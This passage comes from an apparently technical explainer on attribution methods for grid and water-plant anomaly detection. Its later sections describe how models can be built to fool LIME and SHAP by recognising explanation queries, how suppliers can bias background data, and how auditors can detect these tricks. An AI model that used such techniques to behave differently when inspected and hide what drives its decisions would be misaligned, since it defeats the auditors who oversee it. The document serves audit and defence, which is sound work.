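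Simulation would resolve most of this, and the computing time looks manageable. At 50 processor hours per grid, a complete check of all 150 altered grids would take about 7,500 hours, or 15% of the time Nauck and colleagues used to produce the data. Simulating only the faults at the one bus that each removal was supposed to help would take roughly 100 hours, if every bus takes about the same time. This smaller check would show how much of the 45% was real, but not whether other buses had become worse.

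Two of the researchers, Sadric and Schäfer, have since moved in this direction with *Toward Explainable GNN-Based Dynamic Stability Assessment via Joint Feature Attribution* (2026). They propose dividing a prediction among buses, lines and grid-wide conditions, using the state of the grid before the outage as the reference. That state is a real operating point, so it is a clear improvement on a bus that is half inverter. They prove that the scores add up to the change in the prediction and call this a first formal guarantee for trustworthy explanations. The lopsided model's scores also add up this way, so the guarantee does not show that an explanation matches the physics. To check that, Sadric and Schäfer suggest simulating the grid again to see whether the highlighted components influence its stability.

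## Water-plant alarms that name the wrong sensor

Researchers who study water plants can check an alarm's explanation against a known cause, which grid researchers usually cannot do. They attack a small test plant themselves and record which component they manipulated and when. Most of this work uses the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) in Singapore, a working purification plant with six stages. It produces about five gallons of treated water a minute, according to *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026). Its 2015 data set covers seven days of normal operation and four days with 41 staged attacks. The plant records 51 sensors and actuators (devices that act on the process, such as pumps and valves) every second. In a component name such as LIT101, the letters give the type (LIT is a level sensor) and the first digit gives the stage.

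### From a prediction to a list of components

The usual anomaly detector trains only on normal operation, because real attacks are rare and differ from one another. It takes the last 50 readings of every component and predicts the next reading of each. When the actual readings arrive, it calculates the average squared error:

$$E_t=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\big(x_{t,j}-\hat x_{t,j}\big)^2$$

Here *d* is the number of components, *x* is a reading and *x̂* is the prediction for it. The alarm sounds when the error passes a threshold. In *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) set the threshold for their neural networks so that the error passed it on only one in 2,000 normal readings. (ICS stands for industrial control systems.) At one reading a second, the error would still pass the threshold about 43 times a day during normal operation.

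The error covers the whole plant, so the alarm alone does not identify a component. The simplest explanation ranks components by their individual prediction errors, which Fung and colleagues call raw error. Attribution methods estimate which inputs produced the error. A saliency map, for example, multiplies each input reading by the slope of the total error with respect to that reading. SHAP, LIME and LEMNA explain one output at a time, so Fung and colleagues applied them to the prediction for whichever component had the largest error. LEMNA, designed for security applications, resembles LIME but fits a mixture of linear models, which can follow a more complicated response.

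*From Graphs to Gradients* (Evangelatos, Diou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that shows why the ranking can go wrong. An attacker fixes a tank's level reading at a low value, so the controller keeps the inflow pump running and the outlet valve closed until the tank overflows. Readings further along the plant change too, but all these changes stem from the level sensor. If the pump is ranked first, the crew will inspect a pump that is correctly following the controller's commands.

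If the downstream readings pushed the error over the threshold, an explanation that names them describes the detector correctly but does not tell the crew where the trouble began. Comparing an explanation with the record therefore does not test whether it is faithful to the detector, as with the tripped lines in the cascade benchmark.

### A test on 156 manipulations

Early results were promising but covered fewer than half of the 32 attacks that Fung and colleagues count in the SWaT data. They report that Kravchik and Shabtai found the right location in eight of ten SWaT attacks by looking at a few of the highest prediction errors, and that Hwang and Lee succeeded on the two attacks they tried.

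Their own study used all 32, plus 15 from WADI, a related water-distribution testbed. Some of these 47 attacks changed several components at once, so there were 67 manipulations in total. They added 89 more on a simulated chemical plant. They trained five detectors, two statistical and three based on neural networks, and compared raw error with eight attribution methods.

Their main measure is the average rank, or AvgRank:

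$$\text{AvgRank}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{r_i}{d_i}$$

For manipulation *i*, *r* is the place of the manipulated component in the list and *d* is the number of components in that plant. A value of 0.2 means that the right component is, on average, at the bottom edge of the top 20%. Random guessing would give about 0.5. Ranking by raw error at the moment of the alarm gave these results:

| Detector | Manipulations detected (of 156) | Right component first | Right component in top ten | AvgRank |
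|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive (statistical) | 128 | 8% | 35% | 0.383 |
| PASAD (statistical) | 130 | 18% | 47% | 0.304 |
| CNN (neural network) | 103 | 39% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU (neural network) | 86 | 30% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM (neural network) | 113 | 24% | 66% | 0.171 |

The CNN was the best detector at ranking the right component first, but it did so in just under 39% of the cases it detected. Counting the manipulations it missed, it did so in 40 of 156 cases, or 26%. The statistical detectors caught more manipulations but ranked components less accurately, probably because they model each component separately and so treat every component that reacts to the attack as another anomaly.

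An AvgRank of 0.187 corresponds to about tenth place in a plant with 51 components, but this average hides a wide spread. The CNN ranked the right component first in 39% of cases and outside the top ten in 32%.

The attribution methods did worse than raw error. With the CNN, the three best of the eight were SHAP (AvgRank 0.224), LEMNA (0.246) and saliency (0.257). They had done much better in a preliminary test, in which the researchers altered a single input in a normal stretch of data. On SWaT with the CNN, the altered component's average rank in that test was 2.6 with saliency and SHAP, 3.8 with LEMNA and 16.4 with raw error. Nothing else in the plant reacted, so there were no symptoms to confuse with the cause. Integrated Gradients, which did well at locating grid faults, was not among the three. Fung and colleagues suggest that no single reference state represents normal operation in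 such a plant.

### Too early or too late

The detector uses a window of 50 readings that ends when the alarm sounds. If that happens five seconds into an attack, 45 of the 50 readings are normal, and the attribution method has little evidence of which sensor was attacked.

A late alarm causes the opposite problem. In one SWaT attack, the researchers who ran the plant raised the reading of AIT504, a chemical sensor, to 16, which shut down the reverse-osmosis stage. The sensor's own prediction error was too small to trigger the alarm. The GRU detector triggered it more than 100 seconds later, after the rest of the plant had reacted and the total error had grown, so the window contained only the aftermath of the attack.

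Fung and colleagues sorted the CNN's detections by how long after the start of the manipulation they came:

| Time steps from start to alarm | Detections | Raw error | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 49 | 52 | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.388 |
| 50 to 99 | 10 | 0.228 | 0.113 | 0.122 |
| 100 or more | 41 | 0.095 | 0.182 | 0.096 |

Only 10 of the 103 alarms came in the middle range, where Fung and colleagues expected attributions to work best. The figures are stronger evidence that attributions do worse on early alarms than that they do worse on late ones. SHAP gets worse after 100 steps, but LEMNA and raw error perform best then. The rows contain different attacks, so timing may not explain all of the difference.

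A fairer comparison keeps the attacks the same and moves the window. When Fung and colleagues started the window at the beginning of the attack, LEMNA's AvgRank improved from 0.246 to 0.112 with the CNN, from 0.242 to 0.083 with the GRU, and from 0.236 to 0.107 with the LSTM. SHAP improved less, from 0.224 to 0.167 with the CNN. The researchers took each attack's start time from the attack log. Control-room staff have no such log, so these figures show the benefit of good timing, not the results a plant would get today.

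LEMNA worked about as well on attacks that the detector had missed. With the window in the right place, its AvgRank on the CNN's missed attacks was 0.106. The data can evidently contain enough information to find the component even when the total error is too small to trigger an alarm.

### On/off valves and pumps

The type of component matters as much as the timing. These are the AvgRanks with the CNN when the window starts with the attack:

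| Manipulated component | Raw error | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 0.162 | 0.085 |
| Actuator with a continuous range | 0.306 | 0.034 |
| On/off actuator | 0.330 | 0.291 |

Fung and colleagues think the attribution methods fail for on/off actuators because the methods treat the states as ordinary numbers. A valve's state is either 0 or 1, but a method may test 0.9, which is an unrealistic input. Also, neither state is unusual in itself, so an open valve is suspicious only if it should be closed at that moment.

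Part of the gap may come from differences between the plants. The on/off valves and pumps are in the water plants, whereas valves in the simulated chemical plant can take any position. The simulated manipulations also changed only one component at a time, and LEMNA's AvgRank was 0.070 for attacks on one component and 0.252 for attacks on several. The effect of actuator type therefore can't be cleanly separated from the effect of a messier, real plant.

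Small manipulations were also harder to attribute, and slow ones were harder still. In five simulated cases, the CNN detector took an average of 1,232 seconds to detect a reading that drifted to its false value, compared with 200 seconds for a sudden change. LEMNA's AvgRank worsened from 0.117 to 0.551, slightly worse than guessing, while the AvgRank for raw error worsened only from 0.075 to 0.147. Five cases is a small sample, but ageing sensors also fail by drifting, so the problem can arise without an attacker.

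### Combining methods, and what practitioners wanted

Because raw error and the attribution methods fail in different cases, Fung and colleagues combined them. They added the scores from raw error, saliency and LEMNA, and gave the last two extra weight for actuators. The combination beat each single method at most time steps, and worked best with a weight of 2.5 and when calculated 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. The researchers chose these settings on the same attacks they used for scoring, so the gain on new attacks would probably be smaller. But weights between 1.5 and 3.25 were best in all three plants, which suggests that the result does not depend on one exact weight.

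They also asked seven practitioners how useful such lists would be. The participants worked on systems ranging from power transmission to the control of unmanned vehicles. They rated hypothetical lists from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). The percentages show how often the list would leave out the manipulated component:

| Components shown | High error rate | Medium error rate | Low error rate |
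|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 (70%) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.57 (50%) | 2.57 (30%) | 4.14 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.57 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) | 4.29 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.14 (30%) | 3.14 (10%) | 4.43 (5%) |

The high error rates roughly match raw error, and the medium ones roughly match the combined method. A list of all 34 components in this version of the data always includes the right one, but it scored only 2.43.

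Fung and colleagues conclude that operators would find the combined method moderately useful and would prefer to see 10 to 20 components. The ratings don't really support the preference for longer lists, because those lists also came with lower error rates. At the same 10% error rate, five components scored 4.14 and twenty scored 3.14. The finding of moderate usefulness is also fragile. There were seven participants, so if two of them had each given the twenty-component list one point less, its average would have fallen from 3.14 to 2.86, below "moderately useful".

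The participants also knew the error rates, which nobody in a control room would know for a new attack. Several complained that false alarms already sent them on "wild goose chases". Fung and colleagues calculated attribution scores only for real manipulations, so the scores don't cover false alarms. After a false alarm, an attribution method will still rank the components and put a healthy one first.

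### Newer methods on the same plant

Later results on SWaT are, if anything, worse. Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution*, calculated attributions over the 50 time steps after each alarm. SHAP and LEMNA ranked the manipulated component first only about 6% of the time on SWaT, but about 70% of the time on WADI. The WADI figures cover only attacks on a single component, which are easier to attribute, but with a gap this large, a supplier's success rate at one plant is a poor guide to its rate at the next. The researchers' own method, which models pairs of components, raised the share from 10% to 25% for SWaT attacks on several components, though their detector had caught only eight such attacks.

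Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, address the confusion of symptoms with causes by changing what the method compares an anomaly with. Instead of general background data, their method uses normal periods in which the rest of the plant was in a similar state. To score component *j*, it finds the three most similar normal windows, puts the readings of *j* from each into the current window, and averages the drop in the anomaly score:

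$$\hat\phi_j=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big[f(W)-f\big(W^{(-j)},W'_{k,j}\big)\Big]$$

Here *f* is the detector's anomaly score, *W* is the current window, *W*<sup>(−*j*)</sup> is the same window without component *j*, and *W*′<sub>*k*,*j*</sub> is what *j* did in the *k*-th similar window. For example, a pump that runs while the tank is low is compared with what it did at other times when the tank was low. The researchers searched for similar windows in compressed data, which they produced in two ways, with a neural network called a variational autoencoder (VAE) and with a mapping technique called UMAP.

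Across 36 SWaT attacks, the VAE version ranked an average of 53.7% of the manipulated components in its top three, and the UMAP version ranked 48.1% there. KernelSHAP, the standard sampling version of SHAP, averaged 5.5%. Picking three of the 51 components at random would average about 5.9%, so KernelSHAP was no better than chance on these attacks.

That is progress, but each version's top three still included no manipulated component for 14 of the 36 attacks. For five attacks (numbers 4, 13, 14, 29 and 36), neither version's top ten included one. No method could have named the right component in attack 4, because the attackers manipulated valve MV504, which is not among the 51 signals that the plant records.

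Comparison with similar states also cannot always identify which sensor is wrong. Suppose a level sensor reads low and steady while a flow meter shows water pouring into the tank. Each reading looks wrong given the other, so the method has to rely on other readings, which may point to the wrong sensor. In the overflow that Evangelatos and colleagues describe, the pump and valve readings would be consistent with the false level because the controller had acted on it.

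Mishra and colleagues also tried their method on a working blast furnace, where it consistently found faults that they had inserted into the recorded readings. They did not alter the furnace itself, so the rest of the process could not react. Saliency, SHAP and LEMNA passed this easy kind of test before they failed on real attacks. The engineers approved of the explanations for real anomalies, which is encouraging but mostly shows that the explanations were plausible.

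Evangelatos and colleagues report the most impressive result. Their method identifies the top component on SWaT almost perfectly when they include many variables. As they add variables, however, the share of correct top components rises while a measure of the whole ranking's accuracy falls. They compare their method only with GNNExplainer, and they don't give results for individual attacks, which a plant would need before relying on the method.

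### Naming the stage instead of the sensor

A less precise answer can be more reliable. *ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) groups the inputs before calculating Shapley values, so that all the readings of one component, or of every component in one stage, count as a single player. The detector has 690 inputs but only 44 active components and six stages, so grouping also makes the calculation much faster.

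Of 21 detected attacks, ShaTS reportedly identified the right component in 14 and the right stage in 19. Ordinary SHAP, with its scores added up afterwards, identified the right component in 6 and the right stage in 8. The paper's table of individual attacks gives different counts of correct components, 13 for ShaTS and 5 for SHAP. In the attack on the unrecorded valve MV504, ShaTS still identified the right stage.

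A high ShaTS score did not always identify the component under attack. In an attack on sensor AIT504, ShaTS gave that sensor 91.7% of the total score, a result that Franco de la Peña and colleagues describe as leaving no ambiguity. In another attack, it gave 91.6% to pump P102, although the attackers had manipulated a different pump, a valve and a level sensor.

The detector in this study also had an unusual advantage, because it trained on labelled attacks. The researchers cut the data into short segments and used part of each for training and part for testing. For 12 of the 21 attacks, the test data came only from the middle of the attack, and most of the data on either side went into training, so the detector had probably trained on other parts of the same attacks. When Mishra and colleagues tested ShaTS with a detector trained only on normal data, ShaTS's top three contained 39.3% of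 the manipulated components.

*Data Driven Diagnosis for Large Cyber-Physical-Systems with Minimal Prior Information* (2025) also tries to identify the affected subsystem, and its predicted causes include the right one in most SWaT cases. Its test set included only attacks with a defined impact and a predictable outcome, which presumably excluded the harder ones.

### Checking an alarm

The timing results suggest staff should not rely on a single list calculated when the alarm sounds. Fung and colleagues recommend using the data historian, the database that stores a plant's past readings. An engineer can go back to before the alarm, move the window forward in steps, and see which component stands out first and which follow. In the AIT504 attack, this search would cover the 100 seconds of false readings before the alarm sounded.

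A single ranking can hide evidence that points to the right sensor. Mishra and colleagues' method missed attack 36, on level sensor LIT101, leaving the sensor out of the top ten in its overall ranking. But their separate timing score was 0.716, which implies that the sensor was in the top three for more than half of the attack. The method takes about 22 seconds per window, which is too slow for a plant that records every second, but it could process 30 windows from the historian in about 11 minutes.

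The component that stands out first is only a candidate, and physical rules can test it. Suppose water enters a tank at five gallons (19 litres) a minute, the outlet is closed, and the tank's floor measures one square metre. The level must rise by 19 millimetres a minute. If the level reading has not changed for ten minutes, then the level sensor, the flow meter or the valve signal is wrong, or the tank is leaking. This narrows the possible causes from 51 components to three, plus a leak, and someone can look into the tank to find out which it is.

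Another check is to compare the plant's behavior with its control logic. This would not detect the overflow attack, because the pump responded correctly to a false level. But it would reveal a valve that opened without a command from the controller, and attribution methods do worst with on/off valves. *SRLR* (2025) recovers the control logic from data using symbolic regression, which searches for formulas that fit, so engineers don't have to write every rule by hand. The recovered rules can be wrong, so an engineer who knows the plant should check them before an alarm depends on them.

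## Models built to hide what drives their decisions

Nobody designed the water-plant detectors to mislead their users, but a supplier with something to hide could design a model to do so without tampering with the sensors or the explanation software. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that based their decisions on race or gender, while LIME and SHAP attributed those decisions to harmless inputs.

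### Three data sets with a hidden rule

Slack and colleagues used three public data sets. COMPAS describes 6,172 defendants in Florida and is named after the commercial tool that scored their risk of reoffending. Communities and Crime covers 1,994 US communities, and German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants. For each data set, the researchers wrote a classifier that used only one sensitive input. LIME and SHAP correctly ranked that input first.

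They then made versions that kept the hidden rule for real cases but led the explanation methods to a decoy, a harmless input that took the blame. In the justice and crime data, the decoys were columns of random numbers. In the credit data, the decoy was the loan rate as a percentage of income. The table shows how often the real driver lost first place in the explanation:

| Data set | Real driver | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys |
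|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Communities and Crime | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| German Credit | Gender | 91% | 85% | Not tested |

LIME ranked the real driver second or third only about as often as any other input. For one defendant, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to zero, and the decoy's went from zero to 0.42.

SHAP was harder to fool. Slack and colleagues think this is because its scores must add up to a fixed total, which spreads the credit over several inputs when no single decoy accounts for the prediction. The models built to fool LIME always made the same decisions as the original classifier, but those built to fool SHAP agreed with it on only 91% of defendants, 80% of loan applicants and 75% of communities. A rule that follows random numbers agrees with the hidden rule about half the time, so 75% agreement suggests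 that the model applied the decoy rule to roughly half of the real communities, and that explanations naming the decoy were correct for those communities.

An auditor can also read more than one explanation. With two decoys, race still came first in 33% of SHAP's explanations for COMPAS. If the cases are independent, an auditor who reads ten explanations has a 98% chance of seeing race in first place at least once. Reading more explanations would not have helped with LIME, because race never came first in its explanations for the same data.

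The deception works because LIME and SHAP query a model with many unrealistic inputs, and the model's answers to these need not match its behaviour in service. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) compares this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them.

### A hypothetical load-shedding tool

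Suppose a utility buys a tool that ranks districts for load shedding, in which operators disconnect some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. The supplier says the ranking depends on demand and on whether a district has a hospital. In fact, the tool ranks poorer districts first for disconnection because the supplier expects fewer complaints from them. When SHAP queries the tool about districts that could not exist, the tool ranks those by demand and hospitals. The explanation operators see therefore omits income.

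Slack and colleagues do not report a real case of this deception in the power sector, and neither do later studies on detecting it, most of which reuse the same three data sets. This is only weak reassurance, because nobody would have a reason to look for a deception that worked.

The tool can't hide its decisions on real districts, however, because the scheme depends on them. The utility could compare how often the tool cuts off rich and poor districts with similar demand. If it found a gap, the supplier might attribute it to a legitimate factor that correlates with income, such as cable age. The utility would then need a trustworthy explanation of the tool's decisions to check that claim.

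### Comparing answers to queries with answers in service

A model that treats explanation queries differently gives itself away if someone compares its two kinds of answers. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, turned this into a test that needs only the model's decisions. The auditor collects realistic cases independently of the supplier and records the model's decision on each. For any new input, the test finds the 15 most similar cases in the collection and checks whether the model decided them the same way:

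$$s=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}}+d_{\text{same}}}$$

Here *d*<sub>same</sub> is the distance from the new input to the furthest of the 15 that received the same decision, and *d*<sub>other</sub> is the distance to the furthest that received a different one. The score *s* is 1 if all 15 agree with the new decision and 0 if none do. The auditor scores a batch of ordinary cases and a batch of the queries that LIME or SHAP would send, then compares the scores. The published version measures the area between two cumulative curves, which amounts to the drop in the average score from ordinary cases to queries. A model that wasn't built to hide what drives its decisions should show little or no drop.

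| Data set | LIME, honest model | LIME, deceptive models | SHAP, honest model | SHAP, deceptive models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30, 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20, 0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.13, 0.12 |

Carmichael and Scheirer report that the test caught every deceptive model without a false alarm. For SHAP, any alarm threshold from 0 to 0.12 would have achieved this. For LIME, the threshold had to lie between 0.11 and 0.12, because LIME's queries are so far from real data that even an honest model looks inconsistent on them. Across ten repeats of the experiment, the two LIME results on either side of that range each varied by about 0.01, as much as the width of the range. The researchers also knew which models were deceptive when they worked out the thresholds. An auditor who had one unfamiliar model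 and a LIME result of 0.12 could conclude little about whether the model was deceptive.

A large drop shows that the explanation is based on outputs unlike those the model produces in normal operation, which is reason enough not to rely on it. The drop doesn't prove that the model was built to hide anything, since any model can behave oddly on unrealistic inputs.

The auditor can use the same scores to repair an explanation by discarding queries whose answers look out of place and generating new ones until enough remain. This returned race to first place in most COMPAS explanations. On Communities and Crime, with LIME and one decoy, it raised the feature that really drove the decisions only to second place.

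Carmichael and Scheirer did not test a model that deceives only occasionally, and they acknowledge that such manipulation can be hard to detect. They also warn that realistic cases can be expensive to collect and that a sudden flood of queries could alert the supplier. A utility is better placed than most auditors to collect realistic cases because it has years of its own operating records.

### Making the queries realistic

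Another defence is to use an explanation method that queries the model only with realistic inputs. Without the difference it relies on to detect queries, the deceptive model would have to respond to them as it does to ordinary inputs.

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja replaced the random changes in LIME and SHAP with software that learns what real cases look like and generates similar ones. They tried three such generators and let the deceptive models train with the same ones. On COMPAS and German Credit, their modified LIME identified the real driver much more often than ordinary LIME when the generator was based on decision trees or on a simple neural network called an RBF network. It did worse than ordinary LIME when the generator was a more elaborate neural network, probably because its settings were poorly chosen. An older method called IME, which calculates Shapley values by mixing the case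 with existing records, was fairly robust without any change.

The modification improved LIME only a little on the Communities and Crime dataset. Many of its inputs are shares of the same population and must add up to one. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja think the data generators did not follow this rule and the deceptive model learned to recognise violations. Power-system data has many more such rules. For example, the power flowing into a bus must equal the power flowing out. If a data generator got this balance slightly wrong, a deceptive model could identify every generated case as artificial.

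Engineers at least know the rules, and could run a power-flow calculation on each query before the model sees it. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) does something similar for computer-network traffic by repairing SHAP's queries until they obey the network's communication rules. The method guarantees valid queries only for KernelSHAP, and only under the rules that somebody has programmed. In the faster versions of SHAP for tree models and neural networks, it controls the background data but not every query. On a grid, repair would also change what a score means, because correcting the power balance after one input changes would alter other inputs too.

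Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, leave the data alone and change the weights. Their Neighbourhood SHAP fills in missing inputs mainly from background cases that resemble the case it is explaining:

$$v(S)=\frac{\sum_{i} d_i\, f\big(x_S,\,x^{(i)}_{\bar S}\big)}{\sum_{i} d_i}$$

The model's output is *f*, *x*<sub>*S*</sub> holds the inputs that keep their actual values, and the other inputs take their values from background case *i*. The weight *d*<sub>*i*</sub> is smaller for background cases that are less similar to the case being explained, whereas ordinary SHAP weights them all equally. Mixing data from two winter nights still gives a plausible winter night, so the queries stay closer to real data. In a test on only ten defendants with a deceptive COMPAS model, the decoy had no effect on Neighbourhood SHAP's scores, and race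 received a larger share of the credit than in ordinary SHAP.

Neighbourhood SHAP also makes a different comparison from ordinary SHAP. In data on bicycle hire, ordinary SHAP gave temperature a positive score on one unusually warm day, while Neighbourhood SHAP gave it a negative one. Both scores were reasonable, because warm days bring more riders than cold ones, but among days that are already hot, extra heat puts people off. A user who doesn't know which comparison the software made could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Neighbourhood SHAP's scores also become erratic where similar cases are scarce, and similarity means less when there are many inputs. Both problems seem likely near a grid's stability limit, which operators try to avoid.

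### Combining LIME and SHAP

Slack and colleagues found that models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, while those built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. Using both is therefore natural. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) describes an image example in which an average of several explanations resisted an attack aimed at one of them.

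*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each input's LIME score by its SHAP score to combine the two methods' different patterns of failure. As a deceptive model gets better at recognising queries, SHAP starts to fail early but gradually, while LIME fails later and more abruptly. The researchers measured recognition with the F1 score, which is 1 for a model that recognises every query and never mistakes a real case for one. On COMPAS, SHLIME's accuracy stayed above 80% until the F1 score reached about 0.75, then declined gradually.

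These tests used models built to fool LIME or SHAP, but none built to fool SHLIME. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents a fair comparison. They also didn't check whether SHLIME explains ordinary models as well as LIME or SHAP does.

Multiplication looks like the wrong way to combine the scores. If a deceptive model reduces either method's score for the real driver to zero, the product is zero, whatever the other method found. In the COMPAS example above, LIME's coefficient for race fell to exactly zero, so SHLIME would have given race a score of zero even if SHAP had identified it perfectly. Two negative scores also multiply to a positive one. SHAP values can be negative, as in the nine-bus example, although Chauhan and colleagues justify the product partly by stating that they lie between 0 and 1.

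An auditor would do better to keep the LIME and SHAP lists separate and investigate any input that ranks high on either. This would cause some false alarms, because the two methods often disagree even on models that hide nothing, but a deceptive model would have to keep an input low on both lists to hide it.

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) tests AXE, a measure of explanation quality, as a way to choose between rival explanations. On rebuilt versions of Slack and colleagues' models, AXE always scored the correct explanation above the others. Someone still has to propose the correct explanation, which is easy with the seven inputs in COMPAS and harder with several hundred.

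### Who chose the background data

A supplier can also mislead SHAP without changing the model, by choosing the cases that SHAP uses for comparison. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit of a company whose model treats two groups differently. The auditor can see all the model's outputs, so the company does not dispute the difference but says that legitimate inputs cause it. The auditor uses SHAP to check this claim. For privacy reasons, the company supplies only 200 cases from each group, and it selects the cases for one group so that the sensitive input looks unimportant.

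The auditor tests whether the samples are random by comparing the model's outputs on them with its outputs on the full data. One test compares the averages and another compares the full distributions. Together they gave false alarms on random samples no more than 5% of the time, as intended. Across 46 manipulations on four data sets, the sensitive input's score fell by a median of about 90% on two of them and about 50% on the other two, and the tests consistently failed to detect the manipulation.

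They failed because they examined only outputs. In the nine-bus example, generator 2 had by far the largest score, +82.6 MW. Suppose that someone picks background cases in which generator 2 averages 15 MW instead of 243.6, and generator 3 averages 385.5 MW instead of 251.2. The average prediction stays the same, but the explanation becomes

$$-102.3+0+72.4=-29.9\ \text{MW}$$

Generator 2 no longer appears in the explanation. Testing the average output would reveal nothing wrong, but anyone who checked generator 2's average in the background data would notice the problem at once. Comparing the full distribution of outputs would probably catch a selection this crude, but Laberge and colleagues made subtler selections that passed this test.

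The obvious remedy is for the auditor to draw the background cases, but in the study the company owned the data and could refuse. A utility that buys a screening tool usually owns the operating records, so it can draw a random sample, recalculate the scores and compare them with the supplier's. If it has to accept the supplier's sample, it should at least compare the average and spread of every input with those in its own records.

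Fresh background data would not stop the models that Slack and colleagues built. The deception worked equally well when they used 5 or 15 background cases instead of 10. Fresh background data also would not reveal that a supplier had manipulated the form of the inputs before training. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that how a supplier divides an input into categories can lower the input's apparent importance, even when the auditor runs SHAP correctly. A utility should therefore ask what the supplier did to the data before it reached the model.

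### Readable models or hardened explanations

These defences all assume that a utility should accept a model people can't read. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) rejects that assumption and argues that high-stakes decisions should use models people can read directly, such as a short list of rules. An explanation that matched a complicated model perfectly could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it is wrong in one case in ten, the user doesn't know which cases those are.

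An explanation can also make a model appear to use a factor that it doesn't. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that the simple model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin argues that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

Rudin's best evidence comes from a project to predict electrical failures across New York City, using data that included engineers' written trouble reports and cable records going back to the 1890s. When the data was held fixed, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by no more than 1%. Larger gains came from reading a model, noticing that something in the data was wrong and correcting it. The most accurate models ended up using only a few meaningful inputs. In criminal justice, Rudin reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predicted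 reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

Deception is also hard to hide in a short list of rules. The models that Slack and colleagues built needed one rule for real cases, another for queries and a way to tell them apart, and anyone who read such a list would see all three. But even a readable rule can have effects that its wording does not reveal. A rule that ranks districts by the age of their cables may in practice rank them by income, even if nobody intended it, as with the two generators that always ran together.

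Defenders of explanation methods can argue that the known deceptions can be prevented or detected. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja conclude that better queries prevent the manipulation, and note that an inspector needs only a few accurate explanations to flag a deceptive model. Carmichael and Scheirer's test detected all ten deceptive models. Baniecki and Biecek note that explanation methods have been useful in autonomous driving and drug discovery, and describe an open debate over whether to repair these methods or train models that are harder to manipulate.

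This is good evidence of protection against the deceptions that researchers have published, but much weaker evidence of protection against a supplier who has read the same papers, as SHLIME's untested case shows. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) concludes that no strategy completely eliminates explanations that make a model look fairer than it is. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, go further and argue that methods which explain a finished model from outside can never certify that its reasoning is fair. If they are right, a hardened explanation can expose a dishonest model, but a model that it does not expose may still be dishonest.

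The objection about accuracy is stronger for power grids than Rudin allows. On the fault-ride-through data, the graph neural network beat linear regression by more than 30 percentage points, far more than New York's 1%. Linear regression is a weak example of a readable model, and a better one might use inputs such as the share of inverters among a bus's neighbours. But boosted decision trees, which are not readable either, did hardly better than linear regression when they weren't given the grid's layout. Rudin's claim is mainly about data whose columns are already meaningful, and much of what determines a grid's stability is in the shape of the network.

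The choice between a readable model and a neural network should depend on the task. A load-shedding tool works from a small table of demand, hospitals and recent outages, which is close to the kind of data Rudin describes. A supplier who says such a tool can't be readable should have to show, on the utility's own records, that a readable model would be less accurate. Stability screening may well need a neural network, but the utility can check its predictions in the most important cases by simulating them, without relying on any explanation.

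## What an outside auditor can verify about a supplier's explanation

A utility can check a tool's decisions against its own records, but it can examine the tool's explanations only as far as the supplier allows. When suppliers keep their models confidential, as they often do, the utility sees only the decision and explanation returned for each case it submits. A regulator without legal powers of inspection sees no more than the utility does.

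### One decision and its reason

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a supplier that gives a false explanation to a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away because of their skin colour but blames their white shoes. The visitor is wearing white shoes, so nobody can prove the lie from this refusal alone.

A dishonest supplier can make the real decision using every input, including the ones it wants to hide, and then explain a different model. This second model uses only acceptable inputs and gives the same answer in the case being explained. Such a model always exists, so an auditor can never detect the lie from a single explanation. For yes/no decisions, exactly half of all possible models that use only the acceptable inputs give the required answer in any single case.

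This holds even though Le Merrer and Trédan make assumptions that favor the auditor. They assume that every explanation is a general rule ("whenever this is true, the decision is that"), which is a stronger guarantee than most real explanations provide, and that the auditor can check that the rule applies to the case and fits the decision.

Over several decisions, however, general rules can expose a supplier's false explanation. Suppose the supplier of the hypothetical load-shedding tool says the tool uses only demand and hospitals, but it actually disconnects poorer districts that have no hospital.

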